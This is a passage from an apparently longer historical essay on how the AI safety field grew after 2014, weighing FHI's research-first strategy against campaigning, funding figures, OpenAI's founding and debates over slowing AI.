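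The field changed quickly after 2014. In *The AI Safety Landscape*, Peter (2016) recalled Eliezer Yudkowsky complaining two and a half years earlier, with some justification, that almost nobody outside MIRI was working on existential risk from AI. At a 2016 conference, Peter found it hard to tell one of MIRI's talks from one by someone with fairly mainstream AI affiliations. He thought *Superintelligence* had set off much of the change.

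Seb Farquhar, who worked with FHI on the Global Priorities Project, estimated how much organisations were spending to reduce the risk from superintelligence. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) gives his figures:

| Year | Estimated spending | Growth over the previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75 million | – |
| 2015 | $3.28 million | 87% |
| 2016 | $6.56 million | 100% |
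| 2017 (forecast) | $10.5 million | 60% |

FHI and MIRI did almost all of the work on AI safety in 2014. Two years later, more than fifty organisations had AI safety programmes. Farquhar left out near-term policy research, and computer science that had other aims but might be useful for safety, so the table measures the community that FHI was trying to build.

These figures support the claim that research attracted people and money, with some reservations. Farquhar assumed that the Future of Life Institute's grantees spent 37% of their awards in 2016. If the awards totaled $6.5 million, that is about $2.4 million, or nearly three-quarters of the year's growth. Most of that money came from one donor, Musk. Salaries also exaggerate the growth. Farquhar assumed that a researcher in industry cost about $300,000 a year, so when someone left FHI or MIRI for DeepMind, the field's spending rose even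 if that person kept doing the same work.

Budgets for strategy research, FHI's speciality, grew by only about 20% in 2016 while total spending doubled, so strategy's share fell by about 40%. Farquhar suggested that it was easier to see how to train someone for technical work. He warned that policymakers might lack long-term guidance as a result, and proposed a master's or doctoral programme in AI strategy. Flynn's advice to wait for better strategy research looks weaker if hardly anyone was paying for more of it.

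In 2023 Britain announced £100 million for a taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute, nearly twenty times what the whole field had spent in 2016 by Farquhar's count. Todd had foreseen something like this in 2013, when he objected that ranking basic research above advocacy was too simple, because advocacy could bring in far more money for research. But the taskforce needed people who already understood the subject, and hired some from groups such as GovAI. If a government had offered £100 million for AI safety in 2014, it would have struggled to find enough people to fund.

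### Colleagues and campaigners

FHI's best example of persuading a fellow researcher is Stuart Russell. Ó hÉigeartaigh told Beckstead that FHI's efforts to raise awareness of AI risk in universities and industry had led Russell to become actively involved. Russell went on to help organise the Puerto Rico conference and to defend Bostrom's book in public. Few people were better placed to persuade other AI researchers, because many of them had learned the subject from his textbook. However, Ó hÉigeartaigh was listing FHI's achievements to a potential funder, and Russell might have become interested without FHI's help.

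A commenter on Dewey's appeal said that once a good idea appears in a well-received paper, other researchers start working on the same problem, and it can occupy a whole subfield. The commenter described Yudkowsky's essays, by comparison, as "more advertisements than formalized research". Others replied that the essays taught people to avoid common mistakes in thinking about AI, which might be more urgent than telling academics that AI was dangerous.

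But AI researchers also supported a campaign. In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute published a letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. Thousands of AI and robotics researchers signed it, including Russell, Hassabis and LeCun. They may have done so because the request came from colleagues, and because the institute's letter about research six months earlier had earned their trust. Many of them were also thinking of weapons that someone might build soon, and a limit on weapons would not restrict most of their own work. The premise is therefore too strong. AI researchers would join a campaign that other AI researchers led, at least when they had to give up very little.

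Working with DeepMind also made some kinds of campaign harder. FHI's researchers met with DeepMind's researchers every week, and they could have lost that access by lobbying for limits on the company. Much of FHI's advice to governments was confidential, which may have made officials more willing to listen but prevents outsiders from judging how good the advice was.

### Acting before the answers are in

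Governments often make rules before scientists have settled the facts. When 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer in 1987, scientists were still arguing about what had caused the hole over Antarctica. The treaty's first version only required countries to halve their use of the main chemicals involved. After the evidence improved, they agreed to stop using them altogether, which was easier to do by strengthening an existing treaty than by negotiating a new one.

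A government can also make rules that help it learn. If it requires companies to report accidents, or to tell officials when they train an unusually powerful system, it finds out things a university researcher could not. People who insist on strong evidence before any regulation may therefore rule out regulation that would provide that evidence.

The chance to make such rules without much resistance may not have lasted. OpenSecrets, an American group that tracks money in politics, counted 158 organisations lobbying the federal government about AI in 2022 and more than 450 in 2023. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill requiring the developers of the most expensive AI models to take precautions against catastrophes. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, and the governor vetoed it.

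The negotiators of the Montreal Protocol could name the chemicals they wanted to restrict and the few companies that made them. In 2014 it was hard to say what the equivalent would be for AI. When American and European officials began to write rules for the most powerful models in 2023, they used the amount of computation that went into training. This is a reasonable measure only because companies had found since 2014 that they could make models more capable by using more computation, so a law written in 2014 might well have relied on something irrelevant.

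The early years may also have been less favourable to a policy campaign than they look. Companies lobbied little about AI partly because nobody was threatening to regulate it. Google, which bought DeepMind in 2014, was already one of the biggest corporate lobbyists in Washington, and it could have reacted to a serious AI bill in 2015 much as it reacted to California's in 2024.

But neither reply applies to modest measures, such as a small office to follow the technology and collect reports of accidents. Such an office would have threatened nobody's profits, and by 2023 its staff would have had several years of experience. FHI and its partners came close to asking for something like this when they proposed a commission to Parliament in 2016, but they did not keep pressing for it after the government let the idea drop.

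### The book and OpenAI

*Superintelligence*, FHI's most successful piece of research, may have made the danger worse. Two of its admirers, Altman and Musk, helped found OpenAI the year after it came out, which added a strong competitor to the race that Bostrom had warned about. OpenAI's later products, above all ChatGPT, led Google and others to hurry.

Altman's reasoning in 2015 was close to Bostrom's in the book. That May, he wrote in an email to Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email later became public in a lawsuit between the two men. Bostrom had also thought a halt almost impossible. He had not recommended starting a new laboratory, but he suggested little else for ambitious readers to do beyond funding research and promising to share the benefits.

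The book's share of the responsibility is uncertain. Musk was already worried about Google's purchase of DeepMind, and both men had the money and confidence to start a laboratory without a philosopher's encouragement. The founders had other reasons, including excitement about what AI could do.

A louder campaign might have had the same side effect, because warning that a technology could give its owner control of the world also advertises it to people who want that control. DeepMind's founders met their first major investor, Peter Thiel, through the Singularity Institute's annual public conference. In 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had probably done more than anyone else to speed up AGI, because he had interested many people in it, helped DeepMind get funding and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was in a position to know, though he may have been teasing an opponent.

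A campaign for regulation would at least have given such people another way to help. In March 2015 Altman called on governments to regulate the development of superhuman AI, so he might have supported such a campaign. But he founded an AI laboratory nine months later. His example suggests that a campaign could have found a rich ally in 2015, but also that people can sincerely ask for a technology to be regulated while they are building it.

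### A narrow field

Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, examined four ways that ideas from effective altruism and the study of existential risk spread through the new field: online forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. FHI used all four, including small prizes for dissertation proposals.

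They criticise these activities for reinforcing one another within a single community. A forecast makes the danger look urgent, a career adviser uses it to recommend safety research, and the new researcher's papers then become a reason for donors to give more. Agreement among these people is weaker evidence than it looks, because they did not reach their views independently. According to an abstract from Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre where Ahmed presented the work, members of the community have also spread through industry, universities and policy organisations, so they continue to influence public debate about AI.

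A campaign for legislation might have produced a broader field, because campaigners need votes. They would have had to work with trade unions, civil rights groups and researchers who study harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination. These groups could have challenged FHI's assumptions as well as supported its proposals. But campaigners who cared mostly about extinction would have been tempted to talk mostly about jobs or privacy, and their allies might have felt used when they found out.

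The narrowness may also have come from too little academic influence. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual world outside academia and may have lost some of academia's strengths by doing so. FHI published many of its ideas as technical reports or discussed them on LessWrong, but, unusually, it also sent papers to journals and conferences whose reviewers had no loyalty to it. Ahmed and colleagues' criticism therefore applies less to those papers than to much of what came later.

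The field also came to depend on very few donors, chiefly Musk and then Open Philanthropy. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, its founder's charitable fund stopped paying grants that many safety researchers had relied on. A membership organisation funded by small sums from many people would have been less vulnerable to losing a donor, though it might have attracted few members in 2014.

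### Slowing down, and who would have paid for it

Until late 2022, people worried about AI seldom discussed slowing it down as a practical aim. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace found this strange. She thought that if someone was about to build a machine that could destroy humanity, preventing anyone from building it was an obvious enough response to deserve consideration, alongside building a safer machine first. Colleagues had often told her why slowing AI could not work, but she thought they accepted these reasons too easily. In her view, they had given up on slowing AI because it was difficult, even though they worked harder on controlling a superintelligence when that proved enormously difficult.

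She also pointed out that countries and companies had held back other valuable technologies, including nuclear power, genetically modified crops and some medical treatments, often without a global agreement. A field that began with campaigning would probably have studied these cases early. FHI's main publications of 2010–2016 include a mathematical model of a race between AI projects but no study of similar depth on how countries might agree to a halt or enforce one. This omission was odd by Bostrom's standards, because the possibility of a halt is the kind of crucial consideration he wanted people to look for.

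Still, nobody has shown that Grace's colleagues were wrong. Slowing only the most careful developers could help the careless ones catch up, and a pause in training could create the kind of hardware overhang Bostrom had warned about. Grace complains that too few people had weighed such points against the benefits of more time, and a research institute could have done this without joining a campaign.

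Advocates add that the same preference for research determined where the money went. The Center for AI Policy's *The Cost of Congressional Inaction on AI Legislation*, from around the end of 2024, called on the next American Congress to "move beyond studies and recommendations". Jason Green-Lowe, who directed the organisation, argued in 2025 that donors were paying for too much research on AI governance and too little advocacy, leaving good proposals with nobody to promote them. He was appealing for money to keep his group open at the time, after the field's usual donors had turned it down.

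Earlier records give his complaint some support. Farquhar found very little work devoted to outreach in 2016, because organisations feared presenting the issue badly. Open Philanthropy calls the Future of Life Institute a "research and outreach organization", and gave it $100,000 for general support in one grant after June 2018, far less than its 2018 donation to FHI. Beckstead and Dewey, who had moved from FHI to Open Philanthropy, may have been right about where the money would do most good, but people trained in research are likely to see its value more easily than the value of lobbying. Flynn worried that an early law would be hard to reverse, and the early decision to favour research may have been hard to reverse for similar reasons.

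Advocates were not always short of money, though. In 2021 the Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin gave the Future of Life Institute cryptocurrency worth hundreds of millions of dollars. When the institute called for a pause on training more powerful AI systems two years later, it had far more money than FHI ever did, but no pause followed. The money may have come too late to make up for the years without it, or a lack of money may never have been the main obstacle.

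### What other organisations tried

No organisation ran a large campaign for laws on advanced AI between 2010 and 2016. But three of FHI's allies tried different mixes of research and public work, and their results offer some indirect evidence.

The Singularity Institute spent the longest on outreach. According to MIRI's *2013 Summer Matching Challenge* (2013), it moved "from movement-building to research" early that year, around the time it changed its name to MIRI. By then FHI and others were doing more outreach, and MIRI's leaders thought their own group could contribute more through mathematics, so the move doesn't show that outreach had failed. Critics had attacked the old institute for publishing hardly any papers, and one commenter on Dewey's appeal complained that MIRI now did little else. The institute had aimed its outreach at gifted individuals and donors, not legislators, so its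 experience is weak evidence of how a campaign for laws would have gone. MIRI returned to public persuasion in 2024.

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge was closer to FHI but more openly interested in power. Ó hÉigeartaigh told Beckstead that it should be "powerful" academically and politically, so that it could turn research into policy. Its founders were the philosopher Huw Price, Jaan Tallinn and Martin Rees, an astronomer who sat in the House of Lords. In April 2014, two years after it began, it had raised less than £100,000 to spend and had not started a research programme. The European Research Council had come close to funding a large proposal but rejected it. Yet the founders and advisers were already consulting policymakers. At least for people as eminent as these, access to government depended more on reputation than on finished research.

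The Future of Life Institute moved fastest, holding the Puerto Rico conference, publishing its open letter on research and attracting Musk's gift within a year of its founding. It then campaigned against autonomous weapons in the same year that it funded safety research. AI researchers did not abandon it, which counts against the idea that a group has to choose between research and campaigning. But Bostrom's book had come out six months before the conference, and FHI had spent years talking to several of the attendees. People might have declined invitations from an organisation without that preparation.

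These groups' histories cannot be separated. Tallinn co-founded two of the groups and gave money to others, Ó hÉigeartaigh worked for both Oxford and Cambridge, and the groups all used the same arguments about superintelligence. FHI's largest AI grant of the period came from the Future of Life Institute, which would have had fewer researchers to fund if FHI had never existed. AI also improved enormously over the same years, and people would have noticed whatever any of these groups did.

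A smaller change would be easier to judge than a complete switch from research to campaigning. A tenth of Musk's gift, $1 million, could have paid several people for three years to ask legislators for research funding and a public office to monitor AI. Most of the safety research would have gone ahead anyway. Flynn or Cotton-Barratt could have supported these requests at the time, and the resulting policies would have been fairly easy to reverse if they turned out badly. Nobody funded such an experiment, so both sides have to guess how legislators would have responded.
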